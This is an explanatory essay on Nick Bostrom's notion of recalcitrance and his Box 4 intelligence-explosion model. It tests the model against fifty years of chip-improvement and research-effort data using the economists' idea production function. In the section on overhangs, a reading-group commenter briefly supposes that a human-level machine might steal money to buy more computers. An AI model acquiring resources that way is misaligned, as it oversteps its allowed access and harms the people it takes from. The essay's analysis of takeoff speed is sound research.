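# Has Recalcitrance in AI Progress Fallen or Risen over Fifty Years of Hardware Improvement?

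## Recalcitrance and Bostrom's assumption about it

Recalcitrance is a measure of how hard it is to make a system more intelligent by working on it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on how quickly a machine of roughly human ability might become far more capable than humans. On his account, the speed depends on the machine's recalcitrance and on the amount of skilled effort, or "optimization power", that goes into improving it.

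Suppose a team of fixed size works on a system year after year. If each unit of intelligence takes as much effort as the one before, the system gains the same amount each year. If later units take less effort, progress speeds up, and if they take more, it slows. These differences grow much larger once the system can do some of the work on itself, because any gain in intelligence then adds to the effort.

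Bostrom classifies possible transitions from human level to superintelligence by length: a slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one days or less. Governments could negotiate treaties and correct their mistakes during a slow transition, but in a fast one they could rely only on preparations already in place. Forethought, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, likewise expects that institutions would have to act much faster than they were designed to.

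No machine has gone through such a transition, so nobody can measure its recalcitrance directly. The nearest evidence is the record of people improving computers since about 1971, when Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor, and, more recently, AI software. Bostrom drew on that record for one of his scenarios, in which roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months. This implies that recalcitrance falls as the system grows more powerful. Whether fifty years of hardware improvement followed that pattern is an empirical question.

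### The equation

Bostrom writes the relation as a fraction:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

In symbols, dI/dt = O/R, where I is the system's intelligence, or system power, O is the "quality-weighted design effort" that goes into raising it, and R is recalcitrance. Bostrom calculates O by adding the effort from the system itself, the project that builds it, and the rest of the world. The world's share includes better chips from the semiconductor industry and published computer science, to the extent that they reach the system.

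None of these quantities has a unit. Bostrom himself calls the expression "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to quantify its terms, and *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017), a paper critical of the book, makes the same complaint. Units matter because the choice of unit for intelligence can turn falling recalcitrance into rising recalcitrance. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, marks the equation as true by definition, since recalcitrance is the effort that one more unit of intelligence takes. The only empirical question is therefore how R changes as I rises. Bostrom points out that anyone who knows the effort and the rate of improvement can calculate recalcitrance as R = O/(dI/dt).

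The table below shows the growth that follows from three simple possibilities, first when a fixed outside team does all the work and then when the system does all of it using its whole intelligence.

| Recalcitrance | Fixed outside effort (O = c) | Self-applied effort (O = I) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Straight line | Exponential |
| Falls as 1/I | Exponential | Infinite at a finite date |
| Rises in proportion to I | Square root of time | Straight line |

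The move from the middle column to the right-hand one marks Bostrom's crossover, the point beyond which most of the effort that improves a system comes from the system itself. Before the crossover, programmers and chip designers do most of the work, and Bostrom expects their effort to grow because a machine that passes the human baseline will attract money and staff. After it, any rise in capability brings a proportional rise in effort. He adds in an endnote that there may be no sharp point, only a period in which the system overtakes its outside researchers on one development task after another.

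Grace illustrates how far an ordinary company is from this condition. Suppose Google improves its search engine so that people find things 10% faster. If Google's own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and this tiny feedback makes the next improvement arrive about 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products also drove its employees' cars and organized their thoughts, a 10% improvement in everything might make the staff nearly 10% more productive, and Google would be somewhere near crossover. The discussion under her post raises a further difficulty, because the outside world also improves. If several AI projects grow quickly at once, each may go on receiving more from the others than it contributes to itself.

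### Three ways to improve a machine

Recalcitrance can rise over the life of a technology, because people usually make the easiest improvements first, or fall, because some improvements make later ones easier. Bostrom's example is a jigsaw puzzle, where the edges are easy, the middle is harder, and the last pieces are easy again because few gaps remain. He thinks the easy gains in diet, education and the efficiency of organizations are mostly gone. He argues that recalcitrance for machine intelligence may well be low around human level, and he considers algorithms, content and hardware separately.

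Bostrom is most cautious about algorithms, the system's core methods of learning and reasoning, and concludes only that low recalcitrance is possible. Programmers might miss one crucial insight for years while they complete the rest of the system, so that the AI leaps from below human level to well above it once they find it. Or an AI might contain a specialized problem-solver and a general reasoner, and always use the better answer. Improvements to the general reasoner would then have no visible effect until it overtook the specialist, after which overall performance would improve as fast as the general reasoner did. People also tend to see a vast distance between a dull person and Einstein, and to lump everything below the dull person together as stupid. On a less human-centered scale, which Bostrom takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that distance is small, and a machine might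 cross it in a month or so.

The reading-group discussion contains a good reply to this. The second and third arguments explain how an observer could mistake low recalcitrance for high, but not why it would be low. The remaining argument relies on a missing insight. This is conceivable, but last-minute insights of this size seem to be rare in other technologies, and nothing ties them to intelligence in particular.

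Bostrom uses "content" to mean what a system knows, including stored facts, skills and records of experience, as opposed to how it thinks. He starts from two programs of his day, the University of Washington's TextRunner, which extracted statements from 500 million web pages, and IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He then imagines a descendant that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old and the speed of TextRunner. It might begin at about human level overall, with its ignorance offsetting its speed. It could read the Library of Congress within a few weeks, and would then know far more than any person even though nobody had changed its algorithms. It would need enough memory to retain what it read.

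Hardware is the most straightforward route. Twice the money buys roughly twice the computers, which can run twice as many copies of a program. Faster machines can also run each copy faster. Bostrom thinks it is less clear whether more computing power makes the thinking better, as opposed to faster or more plentiful. A million dollars could expand a system that runs on one PC by a factor of thousands, but not one that already fills a supercomputer. Over longer periods, manufacturers can build more plants and design chips specially for the program, which might add one or two orders of magnitude. But owners of digital workers would bid up the price of the machines that run them.

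An overhang is a stock of unused resources that a system can draw on as soon as it becomes good enough. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the hardware kind as a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist when somebody writes the software. If the software comes first, the earliest powerful AI is expensive and therefore rare. A content overhang is existing material, such as a library or the internet, that the system has not yet read. Bostrom thinks an overhang of ready-made algorithms is less likely, though he mentions neural networks as a possible past case. Researchers shelved them because they took too much computation to run, then took them up again when graphics processors made them practical.

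### Moore's law and its software counterpart

The hardware argument relies on Moore's law, which is an observed regularity, not a law of nature. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years instead. Writers have since applied the name to several related trends. Bostrom uses it for price-performance, the number of computing operations that a dollar of hardware buys, which he says doubles "every 18 months or so", or grows about 59% a year. Fifty years of growth at that rate would produce 33 doublings, a gain of roughly ten billion times.

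Price-performance doesn't measure progress in software. Researchers measure that with algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If last year's program needed 100 hours on a certain machine to learn to recognize objects in photographs at a given accuracy, and this year's needs 25, algorithmic efficiency has quadrupled. Researchers multiply physical computing power by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. A laboratory with ten times last year's hardware and a fourfold gain in efficiency has forty times the effective compute, so it would need forty times last year's hardware to do as well with last year's program.

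When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. For example, if hardware doubled every 24 months and algorithmic efficiency every 72, their product, effective compute, would double every 18. So Bostrom's 18-month doubling can hold for hardware and software together even if hardware alone doubles more slowly, and he relies on this in the scenario that follows.

### Box 4

The scenario is in Box 4, on pages 75 to 77 of the Oxford University Press edition. Bostrom first works through a simpler case in which recalcitrance is a constant k and the AI alone supplies the effort, applying all its intelligence to improving itself, so that O = I. Then dI/dt = I/k, and the solution is I = A·e^(t/k), which is exponential growth. The doubling time depends on k, and the case by itself does not determine whether that is seconds or decades.

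Constant recalcitrance is "a rather special case", Bostrom remarks, and he turns to one in which it falls. Suppose that before the AI can contribute much, outside effort stays at roughly a constant level c, and that under this effort the system doubles in capacity every 18 months. A quantity that doubles at fixed intervals grows in proportion to its own size. The rate of growth is therefore proportional to I while the effort is constant, and the equation can hold only if R is proportional to 1/I. Bostrom chooses units that make it exactly 1/I:

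dI/dt = c / (1/I) = cI

In these units, c is both the outside effort and the growth rate, so it equals ln 2 divided by 18 months, or about 0.0385 per month. "Recalcitrance falls as the inverse of system power" means only that each doubling takes the same effort as the last, although it adds twice as many units of intelligence.

Next Bostrom lets the AI's own effort count. It again equals I, and recalcitrance goes on falling as before. At the crossover the AI contributes as much as everyone else together, which means I = c and a total effort of 2c. From there

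dI/dt = (c + I)·I

To solve this, collect everything that contains I on one side:

dI / [I(c + I)] = dt

The left-hand fraction splits into two simpler ones, because 1/[I(c + I)] = (1/c)·[1/I − 1/(c + I)]. Integrating both sides gives

(1/c)·ln[I/(c + I)] = t + constant

Count time from the crossover, so that I = c when t = 0. The constant is then (1/c)·ln(1/2), and after moving it to the left and taking exponentials

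2I/(c + I) = e^(ct)

Solving for I yields

I = c·e^(ct) / (2 − e^(ct))

With c set by the 18-month doubling, e^(ct) equals 2^(t/18), with t in months. At t = 18 this is 2, so the denominator is zero and I becomes infinite, which is the "positive singularity" Bostrom reports. The system reaches m times its crossover level (I = mc) at t = 18 − 18·log₂(1 + 1/m).

| Capacity relative to crossover | Months after crossover | Months taken by the latest doubling |
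|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 14.9 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 16.4 | 1.5 |
| 32 | 17.2 | 0.8 |
| 1,024 | 17.97 | 0.03 |

The calculation reproduces Bostrom's figure of 7.5 months for the next doubling. His thousandfold gain "within 17.9 months" needs a small correction. The curve reaches a thousand at 17.97 months, but two days earlier, at 17.9, it is only at about 260 because it rises so steeply near the singularity. The first row comes from running the same equation backward, which gives only 10.5 months for the last doubling before the crossover, because the AI's help starts to matter before it dominates.

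Most of the speed in this scenario comes from falling recalcitrance. If R stays at its value at the crossover but the AI's own effort still feeds back into its improvement, the thousandfold gain takes about thirteen and a half years. In Bostrom's classification, that would be on the border between a moderate and a slow transition.

The scenario assumes that outside effort is constant, that the doubling time is 18 months, that the AI devotes itself fully to its own improvement, and that recalcitrance follows the same pattern past the crossover. The inverse law follows from the first two assumptions. The 7.5 months, the thousandfold gain and the date of the singularity follow from all four. The derivation describes what happens after the crossover but does not determine when the crossover arrives.

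Bostrom's 18-month figure, the factual premise of his scenario, is a guess, and he words it as one. He calls it "roughly in line" with Moore's law combined with advances in software, and qualifies even that in endnote 23 to the chapter. There he writes that investment in chip plants and the number of people in the semiconductor industry have both risen, so Moore's law alone has not delivered such rapid growth per unit of input. With software added, he writes, an 18-month doubling in performance per unit of input "may be more historically plausible". The endnote gives no estimate of how much research effort grew or how much software contributed.

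Bostrom also says that the two scenarios are only illustrations, that many other trajectories are possible, and that the shape of the recalcitrance curve around human level is "not yet well characterized". The singularity comes from the formula, which must fail as the machine nears the physical limits of information processing. (Bostrom writes that the assumption of constant recalcitrance would fail, but recalcitrance falls in this scenario, so the phrase looks like a leftover from the first one.) More generally, he claims only that the feedback that begins around the crossover tends to speed up the transition.

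Benthall considers the opposite case, in which recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, as effort does. The growth rate then settles toward a constant, and there is no explosion. He wrongly claims that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom discusses the depletion of easy gains and says a fast transition could still happen if recalcitrance rose moderately. But Benthall does give a reason to expect a rise. Much of intelligence is prediction, and a program with fixed hardware and data can at best draw perfectly valid inferences at the machine's full speed. As it nears that limit, further improvement becomes impossible. The argument is sound when hardware and data are fixed, but it does not establish how far today's programs are below the limit, and Bostrom's machine can buy more hardware and get more data by reading books.

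### Would the overhangs still be there?

Grace objects that any large gains available without human-level intelligence will probably have been made before an AI reaches that level. Bostrom pictures an AI that reaches human level and then discovers the internet, but Grace questions why a machine that can read very fast wouldn't have read most of it already, on the way to becoming that capable. Similarly, if hardware is cheap and can partly substitute for good software, developers will have bought a great deal of it long before their system matches a person.

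Other members of the group tried to defend the idea of an overhang. One suggested that a machine below some threshold might be unable to read at all, so that the library would become useful all at once. The same commenter admitted that this only moves the problem, because the sudden jump in reading ability then needs explaining. Another suggestion was that a human-level machine might earn or steal the money for more computers. That could matter to a small, poorly funded project, but hardly to one that already has a government's budget.

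AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, repeated the point about hardware in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), so the two statements are not independent. The page adds that when a better AI design spreads across the world's computers, it usually replaces one that was slightly worse, so the gain is the difference between the two designs, however many computers are involved.

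Events have largely supported Grace's view on content. Developers now train language models on a large part of the public web as one of the first steps, well before anyone would call the result human-level. Spare hardware does not look plentiful either. PC Gamer, in *The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated says Google AI Studio lead*, reports the Google manager's guess that the gap between supply and demand widens by a single-digit percentage every day. Google sells computing power, which is a reason to discount the guess somewhat, and a shortage would not stop a laboratory from moving its existing machines to a better model. Still, the reported shortage suggests that few large stocks of chips are idle.

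As Grace also points out, even an intact overhang would help only once. Recalcitrance would be very low until the machine had read all the books. The curve in Box 4 requires recalcitrance to halve every time the system's power doubles, and only a sustained trend in the underlying technology could produce that. Grace thought it reasonable to expect hardware to keep improving quickly, but noted that any other software project would benefit just as much.

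## Why the answer depends on how progress is measured

Since the 1990s, economists who study innovation have been fitting an equation much like Bostrom's to data. This offers a way to test whether a technology behaves as Box 4 assumes. The equation also shows why the unit of progress matters so much, since "harder" can mean more effort for the next unit or more effort for the next doubling.

### The idea production function

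The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Economists call it an idea production function:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of a technology, L is the research effort that goes into it, and δ is a constant for how productive researchers are. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it and note that others have since applied it to computing hardware, agriculture and medicine. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

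(dA/dt)/A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

The duplication exponent, λ, measures how much faster research progresses when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.41 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work.

The difficulty exponent, β, describes how past progress affects future progress. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves whenever the technology doubles, and if β is 2 it falls to a quarter. A negative β would mean that each advance makes the next percentage gain easier.

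Economists combine the two exponents into the return to research effort, r = λ/β, which is the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r = 3, for example, doubling a field's total research to date makes its technology eight times as good.

### More effort per doubling, less per unit

To translate this into Bostrom's terms, let A stand for his system power and L for his optimization power, and set λ to 1. Recalcitrance is effort divided by the rate of improvement, so

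R = L / (δ L A^(1−β)) = A^(β−1) / δ

The effort cancels, so recalcitrance is proportional to A^(β−1). When β is 0, it is proportional to 1/A, which is Bostrom's inverse law. His scenario is therefore the special case in which ideas never get harder to find and r is infinite.

Economists usually report research productivity, which is the proportional growth rate divided by research effort. Multiplying it by the level of the technology, A, and taking the reciprocal gives recalcitrance. The confusion comes from the factor of A, which is needed because economists measure progress in percentage gains while Bostrom measures it in absolute units.

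The effort for every unit between A and 2A adds up to a total proportional to A^β, so each doubling takes 2^β times as much effort as the one before.

| β | Effort per extra unit, each time A doubles | Effort per doubling, each time A doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Halves | Stays the same |
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% | Rises by 41% |
| 1 | Stays the same | Doubles |
| 2 | Doubles | Quadruples |

Recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense falls if β is below 1, is constant if β equals 1, and rises if β is above 1. Effort per doubling rises whenever β is above 0. For any β between 0 and 1, two authors can therefore correctly report opposite findings from the same series. If β is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% more effort than the last, so an economist would conclude that ideas are getting harder to find. But each doubling also contains twice as many units as the last, so the effort per unit falls by 29%, and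 a reader of Bostrom would conclude that recalcitrance is falling.

Box 4 requires β to be zero, or close enough to zero that the difference doesn't matter over the range in question, so falling recalcitrance alone is not enough. In his endnote on the chip industry, Bostrom in effect concedes that β for hardware alone is positive.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use another dividing line. They hold outside inputs fixed and ask whether the growth rate rises as the technology improves. If humans do all the research, the growth rate rises only when β is negative. Growth is exponential when β is zero and slows in percentage terms when β is positive, which they call "fizzling out". They place industries from agriculture to semiconductors in the positive range. Recalcitrance can still be falling in that range. With β = 0.5, for example,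 a fixed team's technology grows as the square of time, which is faster than linear but slower than exponential.

If crowding makes λ less than 1, recalcitrance also contains the factor L^(1−λ), so it rises when a project hires more people, even if the technology has become no harder to improve. Measuring effort net of duplication, as L^λ, removes this effect and arguably fits Bostrom's idea of quality-weighted effort better than a head count does.

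### Estimating r from two growth rates

Suppose that the technology and the research effort both grow at steady rates, g_A and g_L. The left-hand side of the growth equation is then constant, so L^λ A^(−β) must be constant as well. L^λ grows at the rate λg_L and A^β at the rate βg_A, and these have to balance:

λ g_L = β g_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A / g_L

A technology that doubles every two years while research effort doubles every six has r = 3. These two growth rates also determine whether recalcitrance rises or falls, whatever the value of λ. Recalcitrance R is L divided by g_A·A, and g_A is constant, so R changes at the rate g_L − g_A. It falls if the technology grows faster than the effort (r > 1).

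Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. It is exact when both quantities grow exponentially. Otherwise, it works well if effort rises continuously and λ is fairly large, but it can mislead if λ is small. It also gives only the ratio of the exponents, λ/β. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, uses the usual workaround of assuming a value for one exponent. It takes a ratio of 1.25 for software and assumes that λ is 0.4, which gives a β of 0.32.

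The denominator, research effort, is as hard to measure as the numerator. For computer chess, it might mean the people who write the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. A young, narrow field starts with very few people, so its head count grows faster and the estimated r is lower. Spending is no easier to use, because doubling it buys less than twice the research if this raises researchers' pay. Economists usually correct for this by dividing spending by wages. In software, counting only people leaves out the growing amount of computing power they use for experiments.

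### One series in three units

The unit of progress matters even when nobody disputes the data. Imagine a field that starts with 1,000 researchers and grows by 7% a year, while the computing power of its best machine doubles every year. Each doubling adds 3 points to the machine's score on a test, so the score follows the logarithm of computing power. Every 6 points correspond to a doubling in the length of the tasks the machine can complete. These numbers are invented, but the last one resembles a real conversion rate. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that about 6 percentage points of score correspond to one doubling of task length in tests by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

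| Measure of intelligence | Level at start of year 1 | Level at start of year 11 | Researcher-years per extra unit, year 1 | Researcher-years per extra unit, year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 1 | 1,024 | 1,000 | 1.9 |
| Test score (logarithm of computing power) | 20 | 50 | 333 | 656 |
| Task length in minutes | 10 | 320 | 241 | 15 |

All three rows describe the same machine and the same group of researchers, but the change in recalcitrance depends on the measure of progress. Recalcitrance has fallen by a factor of about 520 when progress is measured in computing power, and by a factor of 16 when it is measured in task length. When progress is measured by the test score, recalcitrance has nearly doubled, because the field gains the same 3 points every year while its staff grows 7% a year.

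Effort per doubling gives a more consistent result, rising on all three scales. Doubling computing power takes 1,000 researcher-years in the first year and 1,967 in the eleventh. Doubling task length takes two years, and the effort required rises in the same proportion. The test score takes almost seven years to double from 20 to 40 and would take more than thirteen to double again.

The field's staff doubles about every 10.2 years, so r is about 10 for computing power and 5 for task length. (The formula requires continuously compounded rates, which are 69.3% for computing power and 6.8% for staff. Dividing the annual rates, 100% by 7%, would give 14.) If λ is 1, β is about 0.1 for computing power and 0.2 for task length. The test score has no stable r because its percentage growth keeps falling, from 15% in the first year to 6% in the eleventh.

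Task length in this example is proportional to the square root of computing power. In general, raising a measure to the power k divides β by k, so recalcitrance that falls on one measure can rise on another that grows slowly enough. Here the direction reverses for any exponential measure that takes more than about ten years to double. If β is zero, however, it stays zero, so effort per doubling that is constant in one unit is also constant in any power of that unit. Bostrom's inverse law can therefore be tested more firmly than the direction of recalcitrance. The law still fails if the new measure is a logarithm of the old one. With a constant staff, recalcitrance for the same machine would fall as the inverse of computing power if progress were measured in computing power, but stay constant if it were measured in test points.

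Erdil and colleagues suggest a way to choose between a quantity, its logarithm and its exponential as the measure of progress. They suggest using the idea production function when exponential growth in effort should eventually produce exponential growth in output. This rules out the test score but allows both computing power and task length. The criterion concerns only where the equation fits, not whether the chosen measure should be called intelligence.

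### The dispute over the unit

In a 2018 series of blog posts, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten treated the lack of an agreed unit of intelligence as a problem for the idea of a singularity. In the opening post, Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he describes the theory as a claim about the growth rate of machine intelligence. Such a claim requires a scale for measuring intelligence, and he uses chess as his example in *Singularity Skepticism 3*.

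Chess officials rate players on the Elo scale, where a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score 64% in their games. Felten observes that one could exponentiate every rating to get a new scale, which he calls ExpElo, and predict exactly the same results from the ratio of two players' ratings. Chess computers improved at a steady pace in Elo for decades, so their progress was linear in Elo and exponential in ExpElo. Felten prefers Elo because officials adopted it long before the argument about AI, and because the U.S. Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide.

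Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers a scale like ExpElo more fundamental than Elo. Elo is the logarithm of a player's strength in the Bradley–Terry model, where the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds that one beats the other. A gain of about 120 Elo points therefore doubles a player's strength. Ord still concludes that it is unclear whether "exponential" or "linear" better describes the progress of chess programs.

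A reader of Felten's post objected that only the ranking of players is real and that any numbers attached to it are arbitrary. Felten replied that this is arguably right for chess, but that other tasks have natural measures, such as the share of images a program labels wrongly. His next post, *Singularity Skepticism 4*, weakens that reply somewhat. In its simple model, the error rate falls exponentially, but the value of using the machine stays flat until the machine overtakes people, then jumps and levels off. So even a natural measure of performance can follow a very different curve from the value people care about.

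Task length raises a similar problem. According to the Effective Altruism Forum essay, METR's figure is 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If intelligence were proportional to task length, that one update would have added more intelligence than all previous AI work combined. The essay treats this as a reason to doubt the scale, and suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. In the scale's favor, it notes that employers pay for labor by the hour, so a machine that can handle tasks twice as long may be about twice as useful. The essay's objection would apply equally to any measure that more than doubles in one step, including computing power. Switching to an index that rises in a straight line, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, doesn't solve the problem either. That index combines many tests into one number, and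 the spacing of its units comes from an assumed curve that links capability to test scores.

Many recent models of AI progress measure efficiency instead of intelligence. Efficiency has an obvious ratio scale, since a program that needs half the computation for the same result is twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, model algorithmic efficiency. One simple measure they cite is the time needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

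These models are convenient, but Ord points out that they no longer describe intelligence. If AI systems become twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much AI research, but the AI researchers are no smarter than before. Ord calls the resulting growth a "labour explosion". He considers it something of a lower bound on what could happen, because the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

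Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, while the economics literature uses it for the return to research effort. The two are easy to confuse because both exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but their values differ. If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, Ord's r is 1.5 and the return to research effort is 2. In Bostrom's case, Ord's r is 2 and the return to research effort is infinite.

Efficiency has one advantage for testing Box 4, where Bostrom assumes that the AI's effort equals its intelligence. This is true almost by definition, apart from duplicated work, if the unit of intelligence is a copy of a fixed artificial researcher, but it is a substantial claim about what smarter researchers can achieve if the unit is a point on a test. In another of the Princeton CITP posts, Felten explores a pessimistic version in which a machine's progress in designing its successors is proportional only to the logarithm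 of its intelligence. Intelligence then grows with time T roughly as T log T, only slightly faster than linearly.

Changing the unit in an existing model can't remove a singularity, provided that one converts every part of the equations. Ord notes that if a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm. The exception is a scale with a maximum. For example, the average time between a machine's errors could become infinite on the day its accuracy reached 100%, without anything impossible happening.

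Cunningham and colleagues treat efficiency and capability separately and multiply three quantities: the return to research, the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1%, and the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency rises by 1%. The unit of capability affects each of the last two but cancels out of their product, which is the percentage by which research effort rises when efficiency rises by 1%. Researchers could in principle measure that percentage without defining intelligence.

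The number of artificial researchers that a given stock of chips can run depends on the compute needed to run a trained model, known as inference. Existing estimates of r for AI instead measure efficiency by the compute needed to train a model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that nobody knows how similar the returns are for the two, and that a proper estimate would have to include both.

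## Chip improvement and the research effort behind it since 1971

In Bostrom's scenario, capacity doubles every 18 months while effort stays roughly constant. Chip makers have come close to that pace for half a century, but their research effort grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, according to the best-known estimate. Whether recalcitrance still fell depends on how the growth rates of capacity and effort compare.

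### Half a century of better chips

Moore's law was originally measured by the number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up a processor, on one chip. That number has doubled about every two years since 1971. At that pace, it would have grown by a factor of about three million by 2014. Economists usually give the growth rate as 35% a year, compounded continuously, which is equivalent to a 41% increase each year.

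Buyers care more about what a computation costs. The economist William Nordhaus built a series tracking this cost, starting with people calculating by hand. In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), he found that efficiency improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, and that computer power then grew by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he estimated the total gain since manual computing at 1.7 trillion-fold to 76 trillion-fold, depending on the standard used.

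The cost of computing has fallen at varying rates. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* derives from Nordhaus's figures a tenfold improvement every four years in the 1980s and 1990s. Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023), which allows for new types of chip and for cloud computing, finds that costs have continued to fall rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

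Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, measures the price-performance of AI chips by dividing the combined peak performance of the chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, this measure grew 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the previous generation. Three years with one big product change are a poor basis for a trend, but the growth rate is similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, which is also about 49% a year.

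Purchase prices include whatever margin the seller can charge. Google's TPU v6e, which Epoch prices at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners, delivers 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the GB300. Purchase prices also leave out electricity, cooling and infrastructure, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes about a similar series.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
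|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 41% | 24 months |
| Computer power (Nordhaus) | 1940–2001 | 55% | 19 months |
| Cost of computing (AI Impacts, from Nordhaus) | 1980s and 1990s | 78% | 14 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | 49% | 21 months |

Bostrom's 18 months is within the range of these figures, so his guess about the pace was reasonable.

Yudkowsky (2013) observed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that clock speed, which limits how many steps a processor can perform one after another in a second, had risen very little since 2004. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to add processing units that work in parallel. Programs that need each result before they can compute the next gained little from this, but neural networks gained a great deal because most of their arithmetic can run in parallel.

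### Counting the researchers

The 18-fold figure comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). Co-author Charles Jones's 1995 version of the idea production function allows research productivity to fall as a technology advances. Bloom, Jones and colleagues had already described the method in a 2017 working paper of the same title.

For output, they assume that transistor density grew at a constant 35% a year, so any change in research productivity comes entirely from changes in research effort. They note that a recent slowdown in Moore's law, if there has been one, would only strengthen their finding.

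To measure research effort, they collected the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 semiconductor equipment makers from around the world. These include Intel, Motorola, Samsung and Texas Instruments, as well as firms that are less well known today, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Leaving out the less well-known firms would understate early research and overstate its later growth.

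Much of this spending has little to do with packing transistors more tightly, so the economists used patents to estimate the relevant share. Their narrow measure counts 30% of a firm's budget if 30% of its patents are in the semiconductor class. That class made up 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but 8% by 2010, so the narrow measure excludes most of Intel's budget by then. Their broad measure includes the whole budget of a specialist such as Intel and applies the patent method only to conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba. Some variants also halve the weight of conglomerates and of newer firms that concentrate on products such as memory chips.

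The last step is to divide each year's spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. Suppose a company spent $10 million on research when a graduate earned $10,000, and $100 million when a graduate earned $50,000. Its budget rose tenfold, but the number of graduates it could hire only doubled, from 1,000 to 2,000. Bloom and colleagues call the result the effective number of researchers. This measure gives less weight to less talented recruits if they earn less. Using GDP per person instead of graduates' income produces similar results.

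The calculation uses an American wage to convert research spending into effort, which fits companies like Samsung and Toshiba poorly. If more of the world's chip research moved to countries with lower salaries, the same spending paid for more researchers than the calculation assumes, and effort grew somewhat more than 18-fold.

On the main measure, research effort grew about 6.8% a year while chip density kept growing at a steady rate. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years. The philosopher David Thorstad, among others, has used this result to argue against an intelligence explosion.

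### What the estimate implies for recalcitrance

With both growth rates roughly steady, the return to research effort is simply their ratio:

r = 35% / 6.8% ≈ 5

So density doubles about five times each time cumulative research doubles. If λ is 1, β is 1/5, or 0.2, the same value Bloom and colleagues report.

Each doubling of density took about 15% more effort than the one before, which compounds to roughly a factor of 18 over the 21 or so doublings from 1971 to 2014. But each doubling also added twice as many transistors as the last, so the effort per additional transistor fell by about 43% each time. Over the whole period, density rose by a factor of three million and effort by a factor of 18, so recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense, with density as the measure of system power, fell by a factor of about 165,000.

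His inverse law would have required a fall of three million. Written as a power of density, recalcitrance fell as A^(−0.8) instead of A^(−1).

The difference between 0.8 and 1 has a large effect over 43 years. If the industry had kept its research staff at the 1971 level, with β = 0.2 and growth starting at 35% a year, density after t years would have been (1 + 0.07t)⁵ times its starting level. By 2014 it would have grown by a factor of about a thousand instead of three million, and the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to about eight. So the record contradicts Bostrom's premise that constant effort produces constant doublings, even though recalcitrance fell enormously.

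The exact exponent depends on whose research is counted. The effort figures in this table come from Bloom and colleagues, and the last three columns follow from those figures and a two-year doubling of density.

| Research included | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | r | β (if λ = 1) | Fall in recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main measure | 18-fold | 5.1 | 0.20 | 165,000-fold |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 7.2 | 0.14 | 370,000-fold |
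| Narrow, conglomerates at half weight | 11-fold | 6.2 | 0.16 | 270,000-fold |
| Broad, conglomerates at half weight | 26-fold | 4.6 | 0.22 | 114,000-fold |
| Intel alone, narrow | 347-fold | 2.5 | 0.39 | 8,500-fold |

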